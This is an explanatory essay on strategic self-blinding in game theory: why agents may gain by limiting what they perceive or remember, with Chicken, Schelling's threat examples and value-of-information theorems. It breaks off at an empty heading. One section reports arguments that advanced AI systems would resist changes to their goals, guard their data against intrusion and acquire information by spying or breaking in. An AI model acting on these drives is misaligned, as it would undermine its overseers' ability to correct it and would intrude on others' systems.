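# Strategic self-blinding: when agents gain by degrading their own sensors or memory

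## What self-blinding is, and why a lone agent has no use for it

Strategic self-blinding means deliberately limiting what one will perceive, learn or remember in order to change how other agents behave. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, an army or a piece of software. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. For an agent that acts alone, free information is never worse on average than no information. For an agent that faces others, it can be worse, because they may act differently toward an agent that can see, hear or remember than toward one that can't. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that being deaf to threats can help a bargainer, and theorists have built games in which the better-informed player does worse. According to a well-known argument, advanced AI systems will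 protect their sensors and memory, and self-blinding would be an exception.

An agent can blind itself by giving up a sensor, a communication channel or a memory. A self-driving van that has to merge into a lane of human drivers could fold away its side camera in full view of them. The drivers would then know that the van won't notice if they refuse to yield, and some of them would brake. A seller could email her final price and tell the buyer that her phone will be off until the deadline, so that no counter-offer can reach her and the buyer must accept the price or walk away. A software agent that holds the only key to an encrypted archive could erase the key and publish proof of the erasure. It would lose the archive, but an extortionist could no longer force it to unlock the files.

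In each case, the other side has to know that the agent has blinded itself. If the drivers believe that the camera still works, the van adds to its risk of a collision and gains nothing. Agents that blind themselves nearly always aim for public ignorance, which is ignorance that the other players know about.

### What does not count

Plenty of agents go without information for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone else. The commonest is cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain. The larva has little further need for complex information processing, and brain tissue is expensive. An agent that skips a long report because reading takes time is in the same position. A simple test separates such cases from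 self-blinding: if the information were free and instant, would the agent still turn it down? The larva would have no reason to. The seller with the switched-off phone would. (Some agents might also just prefer not to know certain things, as Bostrom notes, and they too would fail to qualify, since they would make the same choice on an empty planet.)

Deception also leaves an agent with worse inputs, but someone else does the damage, usually for their own benefit, and the victim does not know what it is missing. A radar operator whose screen an enemy has jammed may see as little as one who has switched off the set, but only the operator who switched it off chose not to see and can use that to influence the enemy.

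The case closest to self-blinding is wireheading, in which an agent corrupts its own inputs to obtain a pleasing reading. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button for stimulation and refused food and sex. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) applies the idea to a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make that register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro thinks the problem disappears if the goal refers to events in the world, in this case games actually won. Wireheading and self-blinding both leave an agent with a sensor that no longer tracks the facts. But a wireheader gains from the reading itself, even when alone, while a self-blinder gains only if another agent acts differently because of the blinding.

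### Chicken, and the terms it supplies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that game theory is the usual tool when one agent's best action depends on what she expects others to do, and theirs depends on what they expect her to do. In Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each prefers that the other swerve, and both do worst if neither does. In the table, driver A's payoff comes first.

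| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | -1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, -1 | -10, -10 |

A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. If A is sure that B will swerve, A's best response is to go straight, for +1 rather than 0. If A is sure that B will go straight, A should swerve, for -1 rather than -10. If A is unsure, let p be the probability it assigns to B going straight. Swerving then gives A -p on average, and going straight gives (1 - p) - 10p, or 1 - 11p. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so a driver should swerve if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the other will go straight. Each driver therefore wants the other to believe that the chance is higher than that.

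Saying "I will go straight" does little to make B swerve, because A would still do better to swerve if B did not. A needs a commitment, which is a step that removes or penalises its own later options, so that B must take A's future action as fixed. A could lock its steering or sign a contract to pay a forfeit if it swerves. With these payoffs, any forfeit above 9 is enough, because swerving in front of an oncoming car would then leave A worse off than crashing, and A would go straight whatever B did. B's best response to either step is to swerve.

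A commitment is credible if the other player has good reason to believe that it will hold. The other player must also learn of it before choosing. If B chooses without knowing about the lock, the lock has not changed B's beliefs, and A has given up its only means of avoiding a crash. The first mover here is therefore the player whose commitment the other learns of before choosing, regardless of who acted first.

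Game theorists use information sets to describe what each player knows. An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart when it has to choose, so it must choose the same action in all of them. If B cannot see A's move, B has one information set containing two positions, "A has swerved" and "A has gone straight", and only two possible plans, to swerve or to go straight. If B can see A's move first, the set splits in two and B has four plans: always swerve, always go straight, copy A, or do the opposite of A.

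Self-blinding does the reverse. Covering the windscreen merges information sets that would otherwise be separate. Forgetting does the same later, when a player can no longer tell apart positions it once could.

### Why looking cannot hurt an agent on its own

Self-blinding, then, seems to leave an agent with fewer plans to choose from. Whether it can ever be worth doing depends on whether other agents are involved, and the case of a lone agent is easy to settle.

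Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 6 and a bet that yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. These numbers are utilities, so they already account for the agent's attitude to risk. The agent maximises expected utility, which means it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Without further information, the bet is worth 5, so the agent takes the 6 and the situation is worth 6 to it.

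If the agent can see the result of the bet before deciding, it takes the bet when it sees the 10 and the sure 6 when it sees the 0. Each happens half the time, so the agent averages 8, which is 2 more than it can average without looking. If looking reduced the payoff by 3, the agent would be right not to look, but its reason would be the same as the sea squirt's.

The same calculation works for a partly damaged sensor. Suppose the agent's reading of the result is correct 80% of the time. After a favourable reading the bet is worth 8, so the agent takes it. After an unfavourable one the bet is worth only 2, so the agent takes the 6. The average is 7, which is 1 less than with a perfect sensor. At 55% accuracy, even a favourable reading raises the bet's value only to 5.5, so the agent does better to ignore the sensor and take the 6. The value never drops below 6, however inaccurate the sensor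 is, as long as the agent knows how inaccurate it is.

The general argument is short. Whatever an agent learns, it can still do what it would have done in ignorance. A plan that responds to the information therefore has to be at least as good, on average, as the best plan that does not. In symbols, where s is what the agent observes, p(s) is its probability, a is an action and u(a) its payoff:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid s] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,E[u(a)\mid s] \;=\; \max_a E[u(a)]$$

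The left side is the value of choosing after looking, and the right side is the value of choosing one action for all cases. The two are equal when a single action would be best whatever the agent saw. In that case the information is worth nothing, but it does no harm.

I. J. Good gave a well-known version of this argument in 1967. David Blackwell had proved a more general result in 1951 and 1953, which compares sources of information. If one source is a garbled copy of another, meaning it could be produced by adding random noise to the other's output, then no decision-maker, whatever its goals, does better on average with the garbled copy. The 80% sensor is such a copy of the perfect one. For the same reason, a lone agent can't expect to gain by adding noise to its own camera.

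The result is about averages. One time in ten, an agent with the 80% sensor will see a favourable reading, take the bet and get 0, when it would have got 6 without looking. It may well regret looking, but looking was still the right decision. The same theorem covers memory, because a stored record is a message to the agent's later self. If storage is free and the later self has the same goals and reasons well, deleting the record cannot raise the expected payoff.

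### Would an AI system protect its inputs?

These results are the firmest part of a broader prediction about advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One such drive is to guard against modification of their utility functions (numerical statements of what they are trying to achieve) and corruption of the systems that measure how well they are doing.

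Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators could in principle change its own source code. Such a change affects everything the agent does afterwards, so its benefits or harms continue indefinitely. Omohundro therefore expects these agents to model themselves in detail and deliberate carefully before they alter anything. A self-modifying agent could also delete its own camera driver, but on this argument it would foresee the effect on its goals and leave the driver alone.

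In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects systems to store their data redundantly and with error detection, spread it over different physical locations, secure themselves against intrusion, and detect deception. He also expects them to seek new information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. He argues that a system should divide its resources so that the last unit given to each part contributes equally, and he applies this to sensor hardware and memory storage. A system could therefore shrink a sensor if the resources would contribute more elsewhere, but the reason would again be to save resources.

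Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion, which he calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Cognitive enhancement is one such goal, and agents will tend to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about how far this goes. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and agents have no general reason to seek knowledge that will not help with any decision. This caution seems right, because the theorem shows only that free information does no harm, not that an agent will make any effort to get it.

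In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments for the wider prediction intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. The part about information is better supported than that, because the inequality above holds for any utility function. But it holds for an agent on its own, and Omohundro and Bostrom both knew that other agents could complicate matters.

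Omohundro lists three circumstances in which a system would not want to preserve its utility function. In the first, which he considers obscure, the utility function refers to itself, for example by rewarding the system for the time during which its stored utility function is zero. In the second, which he considers unlikely, the function takes up so much storage that the system gains by deleting parts it does not expect to use. He finds the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent in a conflict may change its utility function so that it values retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even when retribution leaves it worse off, and then reveal the change to its opponent as a deterrent. In Chicken, a driver could achieve the same effect as the forfeit by rewriting its goals so that it loses an extra 10 by swerving, if it could show that it had done so.

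The later article adds cases in which a system accepts changes to its goals under pressure. A very poor system may accept them in return for payment, and a defeated one may prefer them to destruction. All of these exceptions concern goals, and Omohundro does not extend them to sensors or stored data in either the talk or the article. Extending Shulman's case to them would be a small step. In that case, an agent alters something inside itself, the opponent observes the alteration, and the opponent's best response changes. The altered part does not have to be the utility function for this to happen.

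Bostrom briefly acknowledges that an agent may prefer to know less when it deals with others. He lists several reasons an agent might change its final goals, including making credible commitments, satisfying or frustrating other agents' preferences about its goals, and saving storage. He says an agent may also prefer less knowledge if it faces incentives from strategic commitments, signalling or social preferences. For human beings, he thinks such considerations often matter more than simple cognitive gains. He states the single-agent result in a footnote, where he warns that it relies on idealisations that often fail in practice, including the assumption that agents are not transparent to other agents. He does not work out what happens when they are transparent. He says only that strategy complicates the instrumental reasons of superintelligent agents that may face powerful rivals "in ways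 that we do not currently fully comprehend". He is most confident that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly when it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which could leave it with no serious rival.

Transparency matters because the whole proof depends on the claim that an agent which has looked can still act as if it had not. This causes no trouble in the bet, where the chance of the 10 is one half whether or not the agent looks. Driver B's case is different if A finds out, before choosing, whether B has a clear view of A's steering lock. If B does, A locks the steering, and B does best to swerve and take -1. B can still go straight, as it might have done blind, but would then certainly get -10, because A locked the steering expecting B to see it. If B's windscreen is covered and A knows it, the lock cannot influence B. A has to guess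 what B will do, and should swerve if it puts the chance that B will go straight above one in ten. B may still crash. But the proof assumed that the odds are the same whether or not the agent looks, and here A sets the odds after finding out whether B can see.

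## Schelling's argument: the party that cannot hear cannot be threatened

Covering the windscreen helps driver B because A's steering lock can influence only a driver who sees it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) made the same point about threats. A threat works by changing what people expect to happen if they refuse, so it has no effect on someone it never reaches. A racketeer can't sell protection to a shopkeeper who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't contact. Someone who expects a threat can therefore protect themselves by cutting off communication in advance. Schelling adds that this may work even when everyone can see why they did it.

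Schelling first published his essay on bargaining in 1956. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces it to negotiations over American foreign aid more than to the conflict with the Soviet Union. Schelling's main claim in the essay is that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his book, he extends this to giving up things people normally count as part of being rational, such as a working hearing aid and a reliable postal service. To escape extortion, he suggests, a man might drug his own brain, move somewhere conspicuously remote, get his assets legally impounded, or break the hand he signs cheques with. Schelling presents all four as equally good defences, but only the drug and the move are self-blinding, because they stop the demand from getting through. With impounded assets or a broken hand, the man still hears the demand but can't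 pay.

Schelling argued from examples like these and did not prove a general theorem about deafness. Game theorists of the time usually reduced a game to a table of complete plans, which tends to hide who knows what, and when. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling's book with showing them that they needed better tools for analyzing information and timing.

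### Why the threat has to arrive

The argument applies to threats in a narrow sense, where the threatener would rather not do what it threatens, such as calling a long strike over a few cents an hour. A firm that says it will cut its prices if a rival does, and would do so anyway, is giving a warning about what it already has reason to do. Once the other side has refused, the threatener only loses by carrying out the threat, so it has to bind itself beforehand. It has no reason to do that unless it expects the victim to hear the threat and give in.

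The victim must therefore become unreachable before the sender commits to the threat. Schelling points out that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender has already committed himself, because he will carry out the threat anyway.

Some threats, however, work only if the victim has visibly received them, so the victim can avoid them by refusing to receive them even after they are made. A motorist who looks at a police officer's signals and ignores them more or less obliges the officer to write a ticket. If the motorist never looks, the officer may think him merely stupid and keep directing traffic. Schelling says children are skilled at avoiding a parent's warning glance for the same reason.

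Being available can also create a threat where there was none. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo intends to execute a prisoner, and the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him. Angelo propositions her, and when she refuses he threatens to have her brother tortured. As Schelling reads the scene, Angelo had nothing to gain from torture until someone arrived who would care about it and could hear the threat, so the sister would have done better to stay away.

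### What deafness is worth

Suppose a victim holds 100. A threatener can demand 40 and commit to inflicting a loss of 80, at a cost of 10 to itself, if the victim does not pay. There are three possible outcomes.

| | Victim keeps | Threatener gains |
|---|---|---|
| Victim hears the threat and pays | 60 | 40 |
| Victim is deaf, and the threatener knows it and makes no threat | 100 | 0 |
| Victim is deaf, but the threatener does not know and carries out its threat | 20 | -10 |

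A victim who hears the threat pays, because refusing would leave it with only 20. If q is the chance that the threatener knows about the deafness, a deaf victim keeps 100q + 20(1 - q) on average. Deafness is better than listening when

$$100q + 20(1-q) > 60, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Deafness is the better choice when q, the chance that the threatener knows the agent cannot hear, exceeds 1 - d/h, where d is the demand and h is the harm. If the harm is 80, q must exceed 0.1 for a demand of 72 and 0.9 for a demand of 8. An agent that expects only small demands will usually do better to listen and comply.

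The threatener may suspect that the victim is deaf without being sure. If it puts the chance of deafness at r, making the threat earns it 40(1 - r) - 10r, or 40 - 50r, on average, which is positive as long as r is below 0.8. If the threatener is 70% sure that the victim is deaf, it will still make the threat, and the victim will end up with 20. The protection also depends on the threatener losing 10 when it punishes. If it lost nothing, any chance that the victim could hear would make the threat worth trying. If it gained from the harm itself, as a robber does, deafness would not protect the victim.

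The example also assumes that the threatener can bind itself. Otherwise, after a refusal, it would save the 10 by not carrying out the threat. Field (2014) argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that Schelling's account of nuclear deterrence has a related weakness, because it does not follow from the assumption that both sides are rational and self-interested. If the threatener can't bind itself and the victim knows this, the victim can listen, refuse and keep 100. The victim would also keep 100 if the threatener knew that the victim was what the philosopher Derek Parfit called a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in. Deafness therefore helps only a victim who would otherwise yield to a credible threat.

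### Refusing to hear about a commitment

An agent may also want to avoid learning that the other side has committed itself, even when there is no threat. Schelling imagines a society in which anyone who adds "cross my heart" to an offer can never go back on it. If a buyer is the first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only take the offer or leave it. Committing by post is riskier, because an offer binds the writer when they sign it, but the reader learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer signs at $16,000 and the seller signs at $19,000 before either letter arrives, there is no sale.

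Suppose the seller knows that the buyer can't receive mail. He would never learn of a commitment she signed, so it couldn't stop him from signing one too. She has therefore lost the chance to be the first mover, and she can prevent a deadlock only by not signing. A buyer who doesn't recognise the ceremony has the same advantage, as long as the seller knows that he doesn't.

The best-known image of this tactic comes from Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist. In *On Escalation* (1965), he describes a player of Chicken who gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out the window once the car is moving fast. Kahn called the general approach the "rationality of irrationality". In extracts collected by the Hudson Institute, he defines it as a class of tactics in which irrational conduct, or the expectation of it, brings a rational advantage.

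Without a wheel, however, the driver can't swerve no matter what he sees, so the glasses hardly matter. If he keeps the wheel and wears only the glasses, he is in the same position as driver B behind the covered windscreen. The glasses take away the other driver's way of winning but don't give the wearer one.

### Refusing to hear pleas and offers

An agent that has taken a position may want to avoid hearing anything that could talk it out of it. Schelling's example is a pair of parachutists who have landed in different places and need to meet, though neither wants to walk. One radios his location, says that his transmitter works but his receiver doesn't, and adds that he will wait there. The other can't negotiate a meeting point halfway, because the first wouldn't hear him, so he has to do all the walking.

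Schelling tried a related version on an informal sample of people. One player knew where both were, the other knew only their own position, and each knew what the other knew. Most of the ignorant players stayed where they were, and nearly all the informed players walked the whole way. This is some evidence that people see how to exploit public ignorance. But Schelling assigned the ignorance, so we can't learn from this whether anyone would have chosen it.

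A commitment made through a third party can also be more secure if that party can't receive offers. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and he bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that she will otherwise sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. The bet firmly commits the buyer only if the seller can't reach the third party, or can do so only at great expense.

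Businesses do something similar when they hand unpaid bills to a collection agency. Schelling describes this as a way to make communication one-sided, so that the business is unavailable to hear debtors' pleas or threats. Here the party making the demand is the one that doesn't listen. Deafness can therefore help an extortionist as well as a victim, because a victim has no reason to plead for mercy with someone who can't hear him.

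### Do real practices remove information or options?

The use of outside troops against rioters is one of the closest real cases to self-blinding. Local police must go on living among the people they are trying to control, and a crowd can make them fear ostracism or violence without saying a word. Schelling notes that state troops put down the Detroit race riot of 1943 after the local police had failed. He suggests that federal troops in Little Rock, and foreign-language troops elsewhere, may have been harder to intimidate partly because they were worse at picking up such threats. A government that chooses these troops reduces the information they receive without reducing their options, since they can still advance, hold back or leave. However, these examples don't show how much the deafness itself contributed, because outsiders also go home afterwards, which makes it harder to take revenge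 on them, and state troops may have been more numerous or better armed than the police.

Official statistics are a clearer case. One part of a government may want accurate income figures while another wants the same figures to collect taxes. People who expect the tax office to see their answers have a reason to lie, so governments have looked for ways to guarantee that the statistical agency will not share what it learns. Similarly, companies give trade secrets to a bureau that has committed to destroying the individual figures after calculating totals and averages. The tax office and the rival companies keep all their powers but give up information to make other people more honest. Schelling thinks such arrangements need an intermediary because nobody can convincingly promise to forget something.

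Many of Schelling's other examples involve removing options. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The townspeople could still hear the pirates' demands, but they faced severe punishment for paying. A time lock on a bank vault has a similar effect on a manager facing a robber. The compulsory secret ballot keeps a voter from proving how he voted, so someone who threatens him can't see whether he obeyed.

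A messenger sent with a final offer and a deadline is a mixed case. If the sender is too far away to consult in time, the messenger can't get permission to concede. Breaking the link between them removes information, but the other side gives way because the messenger has no authority to accept less. The same would be true of troops whose government had put them beyond the reach of a recall order.

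Schelling also suggests a law requiring that a kidnap victim's friends and relatives be confined immediately, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to contact, though he admits this may be impractical. This law would come close to pure deafness, but the state would impose it on people who might badly want to hear. Tactics that remove options are probably more common than deafness because they are easier to prove. A truck can carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm, but a man who has switched off his hearing aid can switch it back on.

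### How deafness fails

Deafness is very dangerous when the threatener doesn't know about it, so Schelling wants soldiers facing a riot to show that they aren't taking anything in. They should keep moving, avoid eye contact, and not blush at insults. Kahn makes a similar point about his driver, who wins if the other driver is watching but has a problem if she isn't.

An agent that goes deaf also misses messages it would have wanted. A warning that someone will fight if attacked can save both sides from a war, but an agent can't sort warnings from threats without first receiving both. In the earlier example, deafness that everyone knows about saves 40 each time it prevents a threat. If a threat would otherwise come only one time in ten, the average saving is 4, and deafness is a mistake if the lost warnings are worth more than that. An intermediary could pass on warnings and hold back threats,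 but threateners would then have a reason to disguise threats as warnings.

Missing an offer can be just as harmful. Schelling describes two people who can't communicate and both walk to a distant house because it is the only obvious meeting place on the map. They may have started close together and could have arranged a much shorter walk. Being unreachable is also a handicap after a threat has failed, when both sides would like to find a way out of the threatener's commitment but can't discuss one.

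The danger is greater when neither side can hear the other. In Chicken, a driver can then no longer win by showing the other a locked steering wheel, but may still go straight in the hope that the other will swerve. If both drivers lock their wheels without learning that the other has done so, they crash. Schelling thinks that awareness of this danger may discourage people from committing themselves at all. Kahn was less reassuring about governments. In a passage quoted in a 1965 review in The New York Review of Books, he warned that the chance of war from playing Chicken once too often may be very high. He feared that governments might learn only after peace had failed that they could not all stand firm on incompatible positions.

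Two sides can end up in this position without choosing to be deaf if the news arrives too late. In 1957, striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. Schelling suggests that an engine driver could respond by setting the throttle to a slow speed, climbing down where the strikers could see him, and getting back on after the train had passed through the station. The strikers would then have to move, since he could no longer stop the train. They could defeat this plan by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they convinced him of this before he left the cab. Otherwise, the train would be rolling with nobody at the controls towards people who couldn't get off the track.

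## Theorems on when more information makes a player worse off

Schelling argued from cases, and game theorists have since worked out conditions under which his conclusion holds. A small card game shows the effect. Someone lays a card face down, equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then player 2 names one. If they name the same colour, each gets 2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

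Suppose neither player has seen the card. Player 2 then learns nothing about its colour from player 1's guess. Player 2 would earn 2 for certain by copying the guess, but would earn 6 half the time, or 3 on average, by naming the other colour. Player 2 therefore names the other colour, and each player expects 3.

Now suppose player 1 has looked at the card and player 2 knows it. If player 1 names the true colour, player 2 gets 2 by copying and 0 by disagreeing, so player 2 copies and each gets 2. Player 1 can't do better by lying, because a lie also earns 2 as long as player 2 copies whatever it hears, and the truth would earn more if player 2 sometimes disagreed. Telling the truth and copying are therefore best responses to each other, which makes them an equilibrium, and every other equilibrium of this version also gives each player 2. Looking has left both players a point worse off.

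If player 1 looks secretly and names the true colour, player 2 still assumes the guess is blind and names the other colour, so player 1 gets 6.

| | Player 2's reply | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has not looked, and player 2 knows it | Names the other colour | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1 has looked, and player 2 knows it | Copies | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1 has looked, but player 2 thinks it has not | Names the other colour | 6 | 0 |

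Player 2 may also be unsure whether player 1 has looked. Let q be the probability it assigns to this, and suppose that a player 1 who has not looked picks a colour at random. The guess is then wrong with probability (1 - q)/2, so player 2 earns 3(1 - q) on average by disagreeing. Copying earns 2, which is more once q exceeds 1/3. Player 1 therefore gains little from merely being able to hide whether it looked. If it could peek for free and unobserved, it would have a strong incentive to do so, player 2 would work this out and copy, and both would end up with 2. Player 1 can expect 3 only if it proves that it has not looked.

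### Information that the others do not know about

Neyman (1991) argues in *The Positive Value of Information* that examples like this one make the wrong comparison. The first two rows of the table belong to different games, because player 2 starts with different knowledge in each. Neyman argues that the two cases should be compared within a single larger game that contains both. He shows that a player who receives finer information, while everyone else's information stays the same, cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

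The version with q is a larger game of this kind. When q is below 1/3, player 2 disagrees, and player 1 gets 6 if it has looked and 3 if it has not. When q is above 1/3, player 2 copies, and player 1 gets 2 either way. Having looked never leaves player 1 worse off, for the same reason as with a lone agent. Player 2 can't adjust to something it doesn't observe, so a player 1 who has looked can still pick a colour at random and do as well as if it had not. Player 1 is hurt when q rises past 1/3, which is a change in player 2's information.

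Neyman is right about the cause of the loss. But if the other players can see whether a player chooses to look, that player is choosing which of the two games to play, and the comparison Neyman objects to is the relevant one for that choice.

### Games of pure conflict

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, find that zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are the only class of games in which openly acquiring information never makes a player worse off. Even this holds only if the players have common beliefs, meaning that they start from the same probabilities.

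A short argument shows why the holder of the information is safe. Let X be the set of plans open to a player, Y the set open to its opponent, and u(x, y) the player's expected payoff. The most the player can guarantee itself, even against an opponent who replies as harmfully as possible, is

$$v = \max_{x \in X}\,\min_{y \in Y}\,u(x,y).$$

In a finite zero-sum game, new information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff. It gives the player more plans to choose from, because the player can now make its action depend on what it has learned, and it leaves the opponent's plans unchanged. Adding plans can't lower the highest payoff the player can guarantee, and by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, that guarantee equals the player's equilibrium payoff. The result holds even if the opponent knows about the information and adjusts to it, because the guarantee already allows for the worst adjustment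 the opponent could make.

The card game is not zero-sum, since the two payoffs add up to 6 or to 4, so the payoff player 1 can guarantee itself can differ from its equilibrium payoff. If player 1 has not looked, it can guarantee itself only 2, because player 2 could copy, but it expects 3, because copying is not in player 2's interest. Looking leaves the guarantee at 2 but gives player 2 a reason to copy, so player 1 loses the extra point, which depended on player 2's incentives.

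*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a game of pure conflict. A treasure worth 1 lies in one of two places, and two players each choose a place to search. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2. With no information, each expects 1/2. If only one player knows the place, that player gets 1 when the rival guesses wrong and 1/2 when the rival guesses right, which averages 3/4. Even if the rival knows about this advantage, the rival still doesn't know where to search. If both learn the place, each gets 1/2.

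The zero-sum result concerns information that only one side receives. When both sides receive it, one of them may well be worse off. Mattsson and colleagues describe a second game with four equally likely states. In two of them, a defender who knows the state can guarantee a win of 1. In the other two, an attacker who knows the state can hold the defender to 0. If both always learn the state, the defender averages 1/2. If both learn it only in the two states that favour the defender, and can't tell the other two apart, the defender wins 1 in the favourable states and averages 1/2 in the others, for 3/4 overall.

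A bet shows why common beliefs matter. Suppose one person thinks rain tomorrow has a 70% chance, another thinks it has a 30% chance, and they can bet 1 on it at even odds. The bet is zero-sum in money, but each expects to gain 0.4. If the second person learns that the first has already seen tomorrow's weather, the second will refuse to bet, and the first person's expected gain falls to zero. If the two had agreed on the chance of rain, they could not both have expected to profit, so they would not have bet and neither would have had this gain to lose.

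### Everywhere else

Outside this class, almost any pattern is possible. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir give examples in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who does not, or harms both, as it does in the card game. Some of their examples are coordination games, where one might expect public information to help players act together. They add that even a minor departure from zero-sum payoffs or from common beliefs can make a player reject information.

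Games with a first-mover advantage are a familiar case. Seeing the first player's move hurts the second player, as Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014). Driver B has this problem in Chicken. But Chicken has more than one equilibrium, so a sceptic could suspect that information seems harmful only because the analyst has picked an unfavourable one.

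That suspicion does not hold in general. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies global games, in which players receive private and usually imperfect readings of an underlying economic condition. It gives cases with only one equilibrium where the better-informed player still earns less than its rival. That player knows more about the economic condition, and may know it exactly, but can be less certain than its rival about what the other side will do. The paper compares two players' payoffs, not one player's payoffs with and without the information, so the result does not by itself show that the better-informed player would want to know less.

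### A coarser view in place of a commitment

A partial view can be better for a player than a full view or none. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2020) asks how much of a sender's message a decision-maker should let herself observe when the sender knows how much she will see.

In the leading example, a chief operations officer must decide whether to close a branch. She gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The branch is viable with probability 2/3, and only the branch manager knows whether it is. His "message" is his decision whether to buy new equipment. He gets 2 if the branch stays open, plus 1 if he invests in a viable branch or doesn't invest in a failing one.

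If the officer watches the investment directly, she learns nothing from it. If she kept the branch open after an investment and closed it otherwise, the manager of a failing branch would invest, because investing would earn him 2 and holding back only 1. Investment would then no longer distinguish good branches from failing ones, so she keeps the branch open regardless and is right two-thirds of the time.

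Now suppose a middle manager watches the branch instead of the officer and reports to her. If the branch invests, he reports "fine". If it does not, he reports "bad" half the time and "fine" the other half. The manager of a failing branch who holds back gets 3 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2, which equals his payoff from investing, so he is willing to hold back. When the officer hears "bad", she knows the branch is failing and closes it. When she hears "fine", the branch is viable with probability 4/5, and she keeps it open. She is right about all the viable branches and half the failing ones, or 5/6 of all branches.

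If she heard nothing, she would be back at 2/3. The manager would then invest honestly, but she could not use it.

She could also reach 5/6 by watching the investment herself, if she could commit to closing only half of the branches that do not invest. Without that commitment she would close all of them, since not investing would prove that a branch was failing, and managers would foresee this and invest. The blurred report lets her reach 5/6 without having to make the commitment.

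Whitmeyer proves that in every "simple" communication game where the decision-maker has two actions, she does as well by choosing optimally what to observe as by committing to the best rule for turning messages into actions. A game is simple if her payoff depends on the facts and her own action, but not on the message itself. The result holds for any number of possible facts and messages.

Blurring never beats commitment, because a blurred view and her reply to it together turn each message into certain odds over her two actions, and she could have committed to those odds directly. To show that blurring can match the best commitment, we let an intermediary see the message, draw an action with the odds that the commitment prescribes, and tell her only which action came up. If she follows this advice, the sender faces the same odds as under the commitment and behaves in the same way. We still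 have to show that she will follow it.

Suppose that with no information she would keep the branch open. The best commitment is at least as good as always keeping it open, because she could have committed to that. The two policies differ only when the intermediary says "close", so in those cases closing must be at least as good on average as keeping the branch open. Over all cases, keeping it open is at least as good on average as closing, so it must also be at least as good when the intermediary says "open". She therefore has no reason to disobey either recommendation.

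The argument fails with a third action, because a recommended action can be better for her than "always open" and still worse than another available action. In Whitmeyer's example, a receiver decides whether to fight a sender who may be weak or strong. She gets 1 for fighting a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and she can get 1/2 in either case by taking a safe option. Under the best commitment, she sometimes takes the safe option against a sender she knows to be weak. No report could lead her to do that, since fighting would then give her 1.

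The equivalence can also fail when she cares about the message. For example, a firm might profit from hiring any applicant, but profit more if applicants first got more education. It would like to commit to rejecting less educated applicants, but no blurred report would make it do so, because hiring them would pay whatever the report contained. The equivalence still holds when preferences over messages are slight, provided she could already do better than by acting on no information.

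The number of actions also affects whether the receiver should accept free public facts before the sender speaks. If she must watch the message directly, these facts can lower her payoff even in simple games with two actions. They never do in those games if she can choose how much of the message to observe. With three possible facts and three actions, Whitmeyer finds an example in which they lower her payoff even when she has this choice, though only slightly, from about 1.288 to 1.279.

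Blurring still requires some commitment. The officer must be unable to look past the middle manager, and the branch manager must know this. If the officer could quietly ring the branch and ask what it had bought, she would, and she would be back at 2/3. But she now only has to convince the branch manager that she won't learn what the branch bought, not that she will leave half of the failing branches open against her own interest.

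### Players who may refuse in public

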